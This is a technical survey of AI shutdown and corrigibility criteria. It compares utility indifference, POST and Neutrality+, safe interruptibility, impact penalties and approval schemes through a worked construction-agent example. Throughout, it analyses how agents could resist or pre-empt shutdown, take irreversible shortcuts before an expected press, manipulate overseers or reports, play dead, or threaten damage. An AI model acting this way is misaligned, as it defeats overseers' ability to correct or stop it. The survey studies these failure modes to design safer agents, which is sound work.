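This explains why the conditions require a probability of one. However rare a lapse is, it would be disastrous under some possible aims. The requirement is also a reason to be cautious about test results, since no finite number of successful shutdowns can establish a probability of one.

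Non-obstruction compares the agent's behavior only with shutting the agent down, so it does not require caution. If the agent has made itself indispensable, shutdown is so bad that almost anything else is better.

### POST and Neutrality+

Utility indifference recalculates an agent's reward so that the agent values shutting down and carrying on equally. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025; revised 2026) instead proposes training agents that do not rank the two options at all.

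The criterion is Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). A trajectory is, roughly, one possible life of the agent, and its length is the number of steps before shutdown. An agent that satisfies POST often prefers one trajectory to another of the same length, but never prefers a trajectory to one of a different length.

Thornley defines preferences by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X over Y, and it lacks a preference if it would choose between them at random.

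Suppose the construction agent wants to build walls and has four possible lives:

| | Shutdown after one day | Shutdown after two days |
|---|---|---|
| Better life | 2 walls | 5 walls |
| Worse life | 1 wall | 3 walls |

Under POST, the agent always chooses 2 walls over 1 in a one-day life, and 5 over 3 in a two-day life. It chooses at random between any one-day life and any two-day life, and would do so even if the better two-day life had 500 walls.

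Giving each life a single score cannot represent these preferences. Both two-day lives would need the same score as the one-day life with 2 walls, yet one of them would have to score higher than the other. Preferences like this are called incomplete. Their advantage is that the agent stays neutral about length when one of the lives becomes slightly better, whereas an agent that could rank all four lives would lose its neutrality.

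It would be alarming if the agent also decided at random whether to resist shutdown. Thornley argues that a competent agent would think early and late shutdown were both possible whatever it did. It would therefore see locking the control room as a way to change the odds, not as a choice between lives of different lengths. An agent with no preference between outcomes should not give anything up to change their odds, just as someone with no preference between the ice-cream flavours on a prize wheel would not bribe the seller to favour one. Thornley's argument leads to a condition called Neutrality, under which the agent never gives anything up to shift probability between different lengths of life.

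In one of Thornley's examples, an agent that wants paperclips can allow shutdown or resist it. If it allows shutdown, it makes one paperclip and then has a 90% chance of shutting down early. If it doesn't shut down early, it makes two more. If it resists, it doesn't make the first paperclip, but its chance of shutting down early falls to 10%.

An agent that maximised its expected number of paperclips would resist shutdown, because it would expect 1.8 paperclips if it resisted and 1.2 if it didn't. A neutral agent compares the options separately for each length. If shutdown comes early, allowing it gives 1 paperclip and resisting gives none. If shutdown comes late, allowing it gives 3 and resisting gives 2. Allowing shutdown is better in both cases, so the neutral agent allows it.

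Neutrality does not settle choices in which one option is better for a short life and the other for a long one. Most investments are like this. Thornley therefore derives a stronger condition, Neutrality+, from Neutrality and some further assumptions about competent agents. When two options, X and Y, give some chance to the same finite set of lengths, the agent always chooses X if

Σ u_i(X_i) > Σ u_i(Y_i)

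Here u_i(X_i) is the expected utility of X given a life of length i. An agent satisfying Neutrality+ adds these expected utilities over all possible lengths, whereas an ordinary expected-utility maximiser would first multiply each one by the probability of that length under X.

Such an agent can still invest. In another of Thornley's examples, the agent can earn its user $1 immediately or $3 at the next step. Taking the $1 earns $1 whether the agent's life is short or long, so the two cases add up to $2. Waiting earns nothing in a short life and $3 in a long one, which add up to $3, so the agent waits. Designers can also scale the utilities so that some lifespans count for more, which makes the agent plan as if shutdown at those times were more likely.

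Neutrality+ has an advantage over utility indifference because it lets an agent plan for shutdown, while a utility-indifferent agent acts as if no shutdown were coming. An agent satisfying Neutrality+ acts as if it could not change the chance of shutdown. If its designers give enough weight to shutdown on Friday, it should hesitate to sign a two-year crane lease on Thursday. But because it ignores its own effect on the chance of shutdown, it may also do things that make its overseers very likely to stop it.

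The argument that such agents allow shutdown works only if, for every way of resisting, there is a way of allowing shutdown that is at least as good for each length of life and better for at least one. Thornley thinks this is almost always true, because resisting uses resources the agent could put toward its goals, but he discusses two kinds of exception.

An agent may block shutdown by accident, for example by building its factory on top of the only shutdown button because that is the most convenient site. Thornley recommends having several independent ways to shut the agent down.

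The other, more troubling exception arises when surviving an attempt to resist would be evidence that the agent is powerful. Suppose the agent therefore expects to make 10 paperclips if it resists and survives. With equal weight on each length, resisting scores 0 + 10 = 10 and allowing shutdown scores 1 + 3 = 4, so the agent resists. Thornley replies that surviving with very little effort would be even stronger evidence of power, so the agent would put little effort into resisting and would probably fail. This is less reassuring if a weak attempt could defeat the shutdown mechanism.

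An assessor should also check where the criterion ends a trajectory. Thornley suggests defining shutdown as the receipt of a particular signal. This lets the agent try to avoid accidents such as being hit by a car, because an accident does not count as shutdown. But under that definition, nothing after the signal affects the length of the agent's life, so POST does not ensure that the agent and its excavators stop. The designers have to arrange that separately.

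### Safe interruptibility and eventual shutdown

Safe interruptibility guarantees that an agent learns, in the long run, to do its task as if nobody would interrupt it again. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that gets more reward for carrying boxes in from outside than for sorting them indoors. When it rains, which is half the time, someone has to shut it down and bring it in, so without this guarantee it may learn to stay indoors. Q-learning, a common learning method, is safely interruptible under certain conditions, while Sarsa, a related method, needs a small change. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends the idea to several agents.

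Safe interruptibility does not guarantee that the agent will respond to a particular press. To let the agent explore enough, Orseau and Armstrong allow it to ignore some interruptions, with the chance of responding rising towards one over time. In one schedule they allow, this chance is 1 − 1/log(t) after t steps, so the agent would still ignore about 7% of presses after a million steps.

In *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024) use a weaker definition of shutdown behaviour. They label some states safe, such as the agent having switched itself off, and assume the agent cannot leave them. In the main version, a setting is safe if every sufficiently good policy for the agent's goal reaches one of these states in at most N steps on average, for a given N. This definition allows the agent to resist for a time, even by inappropriately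 influencing the decision to shut it down, as long as it shuts down later.

They accept this weakness because they want to know whether good behaviour in testing will carry over to deployment. They prove that if the test setting is safe in this sense, a sufficiently similar deployment setting is safe too. The bound on the average time to shutdown rises to N + 1 steps, and the result covers a narrower range of policies. The result also requires that no unsafe state closely resemble a safe one. Without that condition, an agent could "play dead" by entering a state that looks almost exactly like shutdown and leaving it much later.

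This could be a useful addition to a criterion that requires obedience, but it is a poor substitute for one. Gunter and colleagues note that an agent with a small chance of switching off at random at every step would qualify. If that chance is one in a thousand, the agent runs for a thousand steps on average, and more than a third of the time it runs longer.

### What each criterion covers

The table assumes that each agent meets its criterion exactly. "No limit" means that the criterion places no direct restriction on that moment.

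| Criterion | Before the press | Whether and when the press comes | After the press | What it leaves unconstrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility indifference | The agent works as if no press were coming | It gives up no task score merely to change the chance of a press | It does what U_S rewards, as far as it still can | Preparing for shutdown; making a press follow bad news |
| Causal indifference | It prepares both for a press and for no press | It gains nothing by changing the chance of a press | It does what U_S rewards | Keeping the overseers informed |
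| Obedience | It must remain able to shut down | No limit | It and its sub-agents shut down | Damage before the press; influence over the request |
| Ensured vigilance | It must not cause the overseers to miss a necessary press | The overseers press whenever continuing is worse than stopping | No limit | Whether the agent obeys |
| Caution | It must keep the average result of shutdown at or above the baseline | No limit | No limit | Particular occasions when shutdown does great harm |
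| Shutdown instructability | All three limits above | As for vigilance | As for obedience | Harm that larger benefits outweigh; manipulation about other matters |
| Non-obstruction, under changes that preserve vigilance | As for obedience and vigilance | As for vigilance | As for obedience | How bad shutdown itself would be |
| POST with Neutrality+ | It ignores its own effect on the chance of shutdown | It does not resist if resisting is costly for the lengths of life it considers | No limit, if a trajectory ends at the signal | Acts that provoke shutdown; whatever keeps running |
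| Safe interruptibility | It learns its task as if interruptions would not recur | In the long run, it does not learn to avoid or seek interruptions | It responds with a probability that approaches one | Irreversible acts; sub-agents; some early presses |
| Eventual shutdown (Gunter and colleagues) | No limit | No limit | It reaches a safe state within N steps on average, with or without a press | Resistance and damage in the meantime |

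## Checking what the agent does before a shutdown it expects

A rule about how an agent must respond when its shutdown button is pressed leaves it free to do almost anything beforehand. If the agent expects the press, it has a reason to act before it happens, much as outgoing governments push through last-minute rules. It can do something irreversible the day before and still follow the rule by shutting down when the button is pressed.

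### Why the agent hurries

Suppose the construction agent can lay the foundations in two ways. The careful plan uses concrete pads that a crane can lift out again. It takes ten days and scores 1, but only if the agent is still running at the end. The shortcut is to pour all the concrete this afternoon, which nobody can undo. It scores 0.7 because the work is cruder. The agent scores nothing for shutting down, and each day there is a 5% chance that its overseers press the shutdown button.

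The agent has about a 60% chance (0.95^10) of lasting ten days, so the careful plan is worth about 0.60. The shortcut is worth 0.7, so the agent pours. If the overseers press the button tomorrow, the agent shuts down immediately, as it does whenever they ask.

Without the button, the careful plan would be worth the full 1, and the agent would have chosen it. The agent switches to the shortcut once the daily chance of a press rises above about 3.5%. At 10%, the careful plan is worth only 0.35. Overseers who distrust an agent may plan to stop it often, but a higher chance of being stopped gives the agent more to gain by acting first.

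An assessor can check whether expecting a shutdown changes when an agent takes irreversible steps by giving it the same job twice, once with a shutdown announced for Friday and once without. An agent that responds to a stop request by rushing to finish its work is a different case, because continuing after the request breaks the shutdown criterion.

Whether a step is irreversible depends partly on how much time and money it would take to undo. With enough of both, the overseers could dig the concrete out, but they care whether they can get back the choice they had for an amount they would accept. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) adds that an early irreversible step in a long job limits the corrections available later, so its effects on everything that follows count too. For example, once the foundations are in, the overseers can still change the roof but not the position of the walls.

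### How the shortcut fares under shutdown instructability

The agent satisfies obedience easily, since pouring concrete does nothing to stop it from shutting down.

Vigilance depends on whether continuing would be worse than stopping, and the overseers make that comparison after the concrete has set. Suppose the foundations are in the wrong place, which leaves the overseers 10 worse off. If they stop the agent, they end up at −10. If they let it continue, they at least get a usable shed and end up at −9. Carey and Everitt calculate both figures from everything the agent does, past and future, so the loss of 10 is in both and cancels out. The overseers therefore don't need to press the shutdown button to count as vigilant. If continuing would instead take them to −12, they stay vigilant by pressing the button, but they are still 10 worse off after the agent stops.

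The result changes if the assessor applies the same test on the morning of the pour. Stopping is then worth 0 and continuing is worth −10, so vigilant overseers press the shutdown button. But they can do this only if they know that the agent is about to pour and that its plans are wrong. If nothing they can observe suggests either, vigilance does not require them to press it.

The caution criterion includes the damage only as part of an average. If the poured foundations will probably suit the ground, the agent can be cautious despite a small chance that they force groundwater into the neighbour's basement. If the overseers stop the careful plan halfway, a crane removes the pads and the overseers end up at 0 for certain. Both plans can satisfy caution, and the shortcut may even have the higher average.

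### Agents that disregard their chance of shutdown

A utility-indifferent agent acts as if no press were coming. It therefore values the careful plan at 1, not 0.60, and has no motive to hurry or to avoid irreversible acts. If the shortcut scored 1.01, the agent would pour the concrete even if a press were almost certain.

A penalty for shutting down with concrete in the wrong place works only as part of the task utility, U_N. If designers instead add a 1,000-point penalty to the shutdown utility, U_S, the correction term rises by 1,000 and cancels it.

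A causally indifferent agent does better in this example because nothing offsets the penalty. If the designers deduct 5 points for misplaced concrete, the shortcut scores 1.01 − 5 = −3.99 and the careful plan scores 1 + 0 = 1. But the designers have to think of the damage in advance and include it in U_S.

An agent that satisfies Neutrality+ treats its chances of shutdown as fixed, but it may still bring gains forward. In the foundations example, its life has eleven possible lengths, since the press may come on any of the ten days or not at all. If the agent gives each length equal weight, the careful plan totals 1, because it scores 1 in only one of them, while the shortcut scores 0.7 in all eleven and totals 7.7. The agent would take any shortcut worth more than about 0.09, which makes it much hastier than an ordinary maximiser.

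Designers can correct this with the unequal weights that Thornley allows. Weights that match a 5% daily chance of shutdown bring the careful plan back to 0.60, so the agent still pours. Weights that match a 1% chance raise it to 0.90, and the agent takes its time. But designers who reduce the agent's haste this way also leave it less prepared for shutdown, because it plans everything as if shutdown were unlikely. It may sign the two-year crane lease after all.

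Thornley also discusses a kind of recklessness that ordinary maximisers lack. An agent that makes money for its user can earn $1 legally or steal $2. Stealing raises its chance of an early shutdown from 1% to 99%, and either way it will make another $100 if it keeps running. An ordinary maximiser earns the $1 legally, because it expects about $100 in total from doing so and $3 from stealing. A neutral agent steals, because stealing leaves it $1 richer whether or not it is shut down early.

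Thornley replies that any agent that isn't fully aligned will sometimes make choices people dislike, and that this one at least lets them shut it down, after which they can retrain it. If it learns to care about the law, so that stealing scores 0 instead of 2, it chooses to work. Thornley expects designers to remove the bad effects of recklessness this way, with as many attempts as they need.

This argument is persuasive for a theft of two dollars. It is much less persuasive for the foundations, because retraining changes what the agent does next time but doesn't remove the concrete. Repeated correction works only if people can recover from the early mistakes, and neither POST nor Neutrality+ guarantees that they can.

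### Penalties for removing options

Designers can make irreversible acts less attractive by charging the agent for them. The best-known method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), was developed by Alexander Turner and colleagues. It gives the agent some auxiliary goals and penalises any action that changes how well the agent could achieve them. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, give the formula as

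R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Σ|Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, a0)| / Σ Q_i(s, a0)

Here R is the ordinary reward for taking action a in state s, and a0 is a baseline action such as doing nothing. Q_i is the best the agent could do at auxiliary goal i after a given action, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose the auxiliary goals are to turn the site into a park, a car park or a meadow. If the agent does nothing, it could score 10, 8 and 6, a total of 24. After pouring the concrete, it could score 2, 9 and 0. The changes of 8, 1 and 6 add up to 15, so the penalty is 15/24, or about 0.63, when λ is 1. The shortcut is now worth about 0.08. If the penalties for the careful plan come to 0.05, that plan is worth about 0.55, and the agent chooses it. But if λ is 0.1, the shortcut is worth 0.64 and the careful plan 0.59, so the agent pours the concrete.

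The auxiliary goals don't have to resemble what people want. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), reports that even randomly generated goals made agents behave conservatively while still doing their tasks. The tests used gridworlds, small simulated environments made of squares.

Overman and Bayati list three limitations. Someone has to compute the best achievable score for every auxiliary goal, the method offers no principled way to choose λ, and it guarantees nothing about how often harm occurs. Their own version replaces the auxiliary goals with scores from several overseers, such as smaller AI models, and adjusts λ as the agent works:

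new λ = old λ + η(loss − α)

The loss is between 0 and 1, α is the average loss the designers will accept, and η sets the size of each adjustment. In tests, weaker overseers constrained a stronger coding agent that was deliberately misaligned, and the violation rate closely matched the target.

This suits mistakes that people can repair. But λ rises only after somebody observes a loss, and even a disastrous loss counts for at most 1. With a target of 5%, nineteen harmless actions return λ to its value before a loss of 1, so an agent that has flooded a basement could soon have as much freedom as before.

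Reachability measures deal with reversal more directly. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), a state that the agent can reach in N steps has a reachability of γ^N, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.99 and each step is a day, a cleared site has a reachability of about 0.74 if it is 30 days away and about 0.03 if it is a year away. As γ approaches 1, the measure becomes the chance of ever reaching the state. If demolition were certain to clear the site eventually, the measure would then count no loss, even if the demolition took years.

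*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) instead rewards an agent for staying able to do tasks it might receive later. This works even if the current task requires something irreversible. It also gives the agent no reason to interfere with other people, for example by stopping the client from felling a tree that a later task might need. But the approximation used in practice does not yet avoid side effects reliably, and the result about interference does not extend to environments with random events.

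All these methods measure what the agent could still do, but correction depends on what the overseers could do without it. The construction agent might treat the foundations as reversible because it could dig them out with its own excavators. If the overseers shut it down, they may lose the excavators too. Designers of a shutdown criterion should therefore measure which options would remain with the agent switched off.

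Soares and colleagues have a more basic objection to penalizing an agent for deception or for blocking the shutdown button. An agent that still wants the forbidden result has a reason to search for ways of getting it that the penalty does not cover. They compare adding such a penalty to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil, when a sensible engineer would redesign the coil. The same objection seems to apply here, because an agent in a hurry has a reason to look for irreversible steps that its designers' measure scores as reversible.

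Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, ranks the agent's goals, which avoids having to balance λ against the task. Waiting for human approval comes first, followed by keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, having a low impact and, last, doing the task. The weights are far enough apart that no task reward can make up for an irreversible step. Nayebi also bounds the chance that an agent with imperfectly learned goals will act without approval, lie or do something irreversible. The bound loosens quickly as the job gets longer. At a discount of 0.95 per round, one of its factors grows from about 13 for ten rounds to about 3,200 for a hundred.

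Nayebi acknowledges that the available measures of impact work for short chats but still need to be extended to agents that use tools for hours. A strict ranking might also constrain a builder too much, since building almost anything removes some options.

### Waiting periods and approval

Designers can also remove the advantage of acting first. Suppose the construction agent must announce any irreversible step and then wait four days before taking it. The shortcut is then worth 0.7 × 0.95^4, or about 0.57, which is less than the careful plan. The agent has no reason to rush, and the overseers have four days to object. With a three-day wait, the two plans would be worth almost the same.

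Software agents usually wait much less time. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a three-tier system. The agent takes low-risk, reversible actions without asking. For medium-risk actions, it notifies the user and gives them a short time, such as 30 seconds, to cancel. Before a high-risk or irreversible action, it must stop and get explicit approval. Thirty seconds is long enough to stop an email to the wrong person, but only if the user is looking at the screen.

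Any such system depends on sorting actions correctly. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) rated 536 software tools for AI agents on a five-level scale of reversibility. The tools' own labels differed from these draft ratings for 118 of the 481 tools that could be compared. Waghmare and Sufi then used recorded sessions to test a guard based on the scale. In all 29 sessions where they could trace an attack to a particular action, the guard required approval for that action. A simpler rule that distinguished only reading from writing did so in 18. The guard added nine requests for approval across 1,209 harmless sessions.

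Their experiments also showed that recovery depends on what somebody saved beforehand and what has changed since. A reversible deletion may therefore become permanent once the last backup expires.

Even reading information can remove an option. *Parallax* (2026) and similar designs focus on destructive actions such as deleting files, but *Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026) studies cases in which an agent can no longer make a change once it has read certain information. The construction agent, for example, might open sealed bids, after which the client can no longer alter the terms of the contract. A system that automatically approves all reading would let the agent open the bids.

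People also get tired of approving requests. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 public reports of AI agents misusing files. Among the cases where they knew whether the user could recover, 40% involved permanent loss. Because the reports cover only misuse, they don't show how often agents cause such losses, but they do show why approval often fails to prevent them. Users who face constant requests may approve everything or turn the requests off. A request may also reveal very little. It might show an ordinary command to build a program, but not that the command will also read the user's private keys.

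*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, similarly warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver. The three-tier design allows systems to learn from the user's behaviour which actions to approve automatically. A system that does this could permanently allow actions the user approved only because they were tired or rushed. The study suggests saving stronger warnings and extra confirmation for actions that are hard to reverse. It also notes that agents look for other routes after a user refuses permission, so a refusal has to cover the result and not just one way of achieving it.

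Zhong and colleagues propose a file system that lets an agent work normally but keeps the original files intact until the user accepts the agent's changes. Agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight of 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects, and the user could still reject the changes in the other three. On 112 routine tasks, the agents succeeded as often as before with fewer interruptions.

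This is probably the best remedy where it is available, because the overseers review finished work while they can still reject it. But it covers only what the system can hold back. The construction agent can hold back a drawing or a purchase order, but not wet concrete. *Parallax*, which saves a copy before each destructive action, acknowledges that a copy cannot guarantee that effects outside the system can be reversed, and recommends human approval for those.

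An agent may also do serious damage through many small steps, none of which seems worth stopping. *The Controllability Trap* (2026), a framework for military AI agents, addresses this with an irreversibility budget. It scores each action from 0 (fully reversible) to 1 (fully irreversible), and the agent must pause for human authorisation when the total reaches a limit. If the limit is 1 and the total is already 0.9, the next action could take it far past the limit, so the framework also requires the agent to show its operator the steps it plans and how much of the budget they would use.

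### Leaving room for a later correction

On Monday, the construction agent cannot know that the client will want a park on Friday. It could obey every request and get approval for every irreversible step, and still leave the client with no good way to change course. Corrigibility also requires the agent to preserve its overseers' ability to correct it, including in ways nobody has thought of yet. In his thesis, Turner writes that "correction is futile" if the agent's changes rule out achieving the right objective.

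A corrigible construction agent would finish the ground survey before ordering concrete, and would choose the removable pads if they cost only slightly more. Before a step that removes an option, it would tell the overseers which option they are about to lose and how long they have to decide. This gives them the information they need to be vigilant while they can still act on it.

The agent cannot avoid everything irreversible, because waiting can be irreversible too. The sides of an open pit may collapse over the winter, and planning permission may expire. Soares and colleagues leave open how much time and effort an agent should spend on preserving its ability to shut down, and the same question arises for preserving options. Most clients would probably want the pads if they cost 2% more than poured concrete, but many would not if they cost twice as much. The overseers should set a limit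 on the extra cost before work starts, since an agent that expects to be shut down on Friday has a reason to set it too low.

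## Checking whether the agent influences when the button is pressed

An agent that expects a shutdown on Friday can also try to influence whether anyone presses the button. The construction agent might book the inspection for a week when the site manager is on holiday, or send a progress report so positive that nobody considers stopping it. If somebody presses the button anyway, the agent shuts down at once, so it obeys every shutdown command while largely deciding for itself how long it runs.

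The rule "shut down when asked" does not forbid an agent from influencing when the button is pressed. That is why the desiderata in "Corrigibility" (2015) cover preventing a press and causing one separately from obeying one.

### When it pays to prevent or cause a press

Suppose finishing the building is worth 10 to the agent and shutting down after a press is worth c. There is an even chance of a press. For a cost of 1, which comes out of the task score, the agent can make a press either impossible or certain. Its expected scores are:

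- leave the button alone: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × c = 5 + c/2
- prevent a press: 10 − 1 = 9
- cause a press: c

The cost does not appear in the last line because the agent never collects the task score if somebody presses the button.

The agent does better by preventing a press than by leaving the button alone if 9 > 5 + c/2, or c < 8. It does better by causing a press if c > 5 + c/2, or c > 10. The agent has no reason to interfere only when c is between 8 and 10.

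Soares and colleagues prove that these thresholds exist in their Theorems 1 and 2. In their formula, the threshold for preventing a press is the task score after manipulation minus p × χ / δ, where p is the chance of no press if the agent does nothing, χ is how much manipulating lowers the task score, and δ is how much it raises the chance of no press. In this example, the threshold is 9 − (0.5 × 1)/0.5 = 8.

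Setting c at 9 may not stay safe, because the safe range shrinks as manipulation reduces the agent's payoff by less. If the reduction is only 0.1, the agent prevents a press whenever c is below 9.8. A more capable agent will presumably find methods with smaller reductions. The lower threshold also rises if the overseers are more likely to press, from 8 to about 8.9 at a 90% chance.

The range also changes with the value of the task. Suppose c is 9 and the agent learns that the building will be worth only 6. Leaving the button alone is worth 7.5 and causing a press is worth 9, so the agent tries to get itself shut down. If the building turns out to be worth 14 instead, leaving the button alone is worth 11.5 and preventing a press is worth 13, so the agent tries to prevent shutdown.

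### Managing the news

Utility indifference adjusts the shutdown reward to match what the agent expects from its task, so the agent has no reason to give up anything to change the chance that the button is pressed. However, the agent can still gain by choosing the circumstances in which the button is pressed.

Soares and colleagues use a coin toss to show why an agent might influence when its shutdown button is pressed. The agent's task utility is 10 if the coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so it expects 5 if it only watches. It could instead build an arm that presses the button if the coin lands tails. A utility-indifferent agent values an action at the task utility it expects given that the button is not pressed. With the arm in place, the button goes unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so the agent values building the arm at 10 and builds it.

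The arm has no effect on the coin, which still lands tails half the time. The agent loses nothing when it does, because the correction term then gives it the 10 it would have expected without a press. The term does nothing for the overseers, who are left with a switched-off agent each time.

This is harmless with a coin, but the same reasoning can make an agent take very bad gambles. Suppose the construction agent can use a tested concrete mix, which is certain to score 9, or an experimental one, which scores 10 if it sets and 0 if it doesn't. The experimental mix has a one in a thousand chance of setting. If the agent can arrange for its button to be pressed whenever the mix fails, it values the experimental mix at 10 and chooses it. In 999 cases out of a thousand, the concrete fails and the agent is shut down.

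The agent also has a reason to remove anything that would press the button after good news. If an arm already presses it on heads, the button stays up only after tails, and the agent expects 0. Removing the arm raises this to 5. Soares and colleagues worry about the case where a person, rather than an arm, presses the button. Suppose the task utility mistakenly rewards height, and the agent gets permission to build sixty storeys on a site meant for a house. The agent regards this as excellent news, but its overseers would stop it immediately, so it has a reason to change how they react.

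An agent that cannot reach its own button may use threats to make its overseers press it. It can commit in advance to doing damage whenever something goes badly. The construction agent, for example, might resolve to knock down a wall if the concrete fails. If the overseers are sure to respond, the damage doesn't count against this plan, because the agent's calculation leaves out cases where somebody presses the button. As with the misplaced concrete, a penalty in the shutdown utility doesn't help. If the overseers might hesitate, the agent has a reason to do enough damage to remove their doubts.

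Soares and colleagues compare this behaviour to evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that would be the best news about how things will turn out. The philosopher David Lewis criticised that theory as "an irrational policy of managing the news". Soares and colleagues suggest that a different kind of counterfactual reasoning might fix the problem, and causal indifference does fix it in the coin toss. A causally indifferent agent imagines something outside the model holding the button up. The coin is still fair in that case, with or without an arm, so the agent gains nothing from the arm.

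### An obedient agent that manipulates its operator

Causal indifference fails, however, if the task rewards manipulation. Carey and Everitt show this in their Example 25, where an agent first decides whether to manipulate a human operator, who is equally likely to want it to continue or to shut down. The operator requests shutdown exactly when they want it, unless the agent manipulates them, in which case they may fail to do so. The agent's task reward is 1 for continuing, plus a bonus for manipulating.

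A utility-indifferent agent plans as if no request were coming, so it takes the bonus. A causally indifferent agent also takes it, because it gains the bonus in the world where the button isn't pressed and loses nothing by manipulating in the world where it is. Both then obey whatever request the operator makes. The operator's silence is a side effect of earning the bonus, not the result of an attempt to avoid shutdown, and indifference gives the agents no reason to care about it.

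Carey and Everitt give the operator's expected utility as −1/4, compared with 0 if the agent had simply shut down. That figure does not follow from the functions in their diagram, which are:

- H = l ∧ (d1 ∨ ε)
- U = s(3l − 4)

Here l is 1 if the operator wants the agent to continue, d1 is 1 if the agent manipulates, and s is 1 if it continues. H is 1 if the operator lets the agent continue, and ε is a fair coin toss. The symbols ∧ and ∨ mean "and" and "or".

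Under the first function, a manipulated operator lets the agent continue exactly when they want it to, while an operator the agent leaves alone sometimes makes a mistake. This is the reverse of the description. Under the second, continuing lowers the operator's utility by 1 even when they want the agent to continue. Manipulation followed by obedience then has an expected utility of 1/2 × (−1) = −1/2. The published −1/4 is the operator's expected utility if the agent doesn't manipulate them.

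Replacing "and" with "or" makes the first function match the description. A manipulated operator then has a 1/4 probability of failing to stop an unwanted agent, and loses 4 when that happens. But the expected utility becomes 1/2 × (−1) + 1/4 × (−4) = −3/2. One way to recover an expected utility of −1/4 is to also make continuing worth 1.5 to an operator who wants it.

| Version of the example | Operator's expected utility without manipulation | With manipulation |
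|---|---|---|
| Functions as published | −1/4 | −1/2 |
| "And" and "or" swapped | −1/2 | −3/2 |
| Swapped, with wanted continuation worth 1.5 | 3/4 | −1/4 |

Carey's (2024) doctoral thesis, *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, reprints the same functions and result, so which version was intended remains unclear. The argument holds regardless, because in all three versions the manipulative agent obeys every request and leaves the operator worse off than either shutting down or leaving them alone would have. An assessor can rely on the example but should not quote the −1/4.

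### How much a patient agent will pay

Both indifference methods assume an agent that maximises expected utility. Thornley proves three theorems about a wider class of agents, and they suggest that the problem has a more fundamental cause than a badly chosen reward.

The First Theorem concerns an agent that can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. Its choice affects only the chance of a press. Under six conditions, an agent that prefers staying on will reliably try to prevent a press, and one that prefers shutdown will reliably try to cause one. Most of the conditions are hard to give up, including that the agent thinks at least one step ahead and that it prefers a better chance of getting what it prefers.

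An agent with no preference either way would escape this theorem, but the Second Theorem shows that such indifference is rare. For example, an agent might discover between zero and five facts in either a short life or a long one, which gives 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one. If the agent can rank every pair of options consistently and always wants more facts in a life of a given length, it can lack a preference in at most six of these pairs. If it is indifferent between a short life with three facts and a long life with two, it must prefer a long life with three facts to that short life, because it prefers the long life with three facts to the long life with two. The same reasoning applies to the other pairs, so each of the six short lives can tie with at most one long life.

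Interfering with a button usually takes time and effort, which might be enough to put the agent off. The Third Theorem concerns how much of this cost an agent will bear. Suppose the fact-finding agent would give up 50 facts now to find 101 at the next step, which is a low standard of patience for a useful agent. Suppose also that it doesn't care whether it shuts down immediately or after an extra step in which it finds nothing. Then it prefers:

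- no facts now, 101 at the next step, then shutdown

to

- 50 facts now, then shutdown.

The agent will therefore sacrifice 50 facts to put off a shutdown. An agent patient enough to give up 100 facts now for 101 later would sacrifice 100. Designers could make their agents less patient, but a construction agent with no patience would never dig foundations, since they are worth nothing until there is a building on them.

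Designers might instead train the agent to dislike interfering with the button. Thornley doubts this could provide much assurance. If trainers penalise an agent for blocking a person's way to the button, it may learn only not to block people's way. It could still build a decoy button, make promises, or get another agent to do the blocking. Even a general aversion to interference might be too weak, because after training the agent may find a much larger opportunity than any it met before. The Third Theorem makes both worries more serious, since a patient agent will make sacrifices to search for methods its trainers missed.

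Thornley replies to this in later work. The Second and Third Theorems assume that the agent can rank any two options, but an agent that satisfies POST has no preference between lives of different lengths. If the fact-finding agent spends time on the button when it could have been finding 50 facts, it ends up 50 facts worse off whether its life is short or long. An agent that also satisfies Neutrality will therefore leave the button alone, as in the paperclip example, and will not give up even one fact to stay on.

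Neutrality answers the Third Theorem if designers can train neutral agents, but it does not deal with Example 25. Neutrality limits what an agent will give up to influence when the button is pressed, and in Example 25 the agent gives up nothing. It earns the manipulation bonus whether its life is short or long, so a neutral agent would take the bonus too. The construction agent might write glowing reports because they bring in a larger budget, and the same reports may keep the site manager from pressing the button. An assessor should check separately whether a criterion rules out influence that requires the agent to give something up, and whether it rules out influence that requires no sacrifice or even benefits the agent. Utility indifference and Neutrality deal mainly with the first kind.

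### Agents that want to be shut down

Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson argue in *Shutdown-Seeking AI* (2024) that wanting the button pressed could be a safety feature. They propose agents whose only final goal is to be shut down. Such an agent has little use for the lasting power and resources that help with most other goals. It also acts as a tripwire, because if it becomes capable enough to escape its restrictions, it shuts itself down, and its overseers learn about the ability before it does much harm. People can get useful work from the agent by making shutdown depend on finishing a task.

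In 2015, Soares and colleagues raised the obvious objection that such an agent might do damage to make people press the button. Goldstein and Robinson think their proposal can overcome this, but that seems to depend on which route to shutdown is easiest. If the construction agent can get shut down either by building for ten days or by knocking down walls for an afternoon, it will knock down walls. If the overseers shut it down whenever it asks, it won't damage the walls, but it won't finish the building either. The overseers need to make honest work an easier route to shutdown than any damage that would force them to press the button. That might be possible for an agent that proves theorems on an isolated computer, but it would be very difficult for one that operates excavators.

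Thorstad's argument for dropping the ban on causing a press is narrower, since it concerns only agents on course for catastrophe. Suppose the construction agent discovers it has been building on the neighbour's land. Telling the site manager will almost certainly lead to a press, so a rule against raising the chance of a press would forbid the agent from reporting the mistake, even though the report would be very useful.

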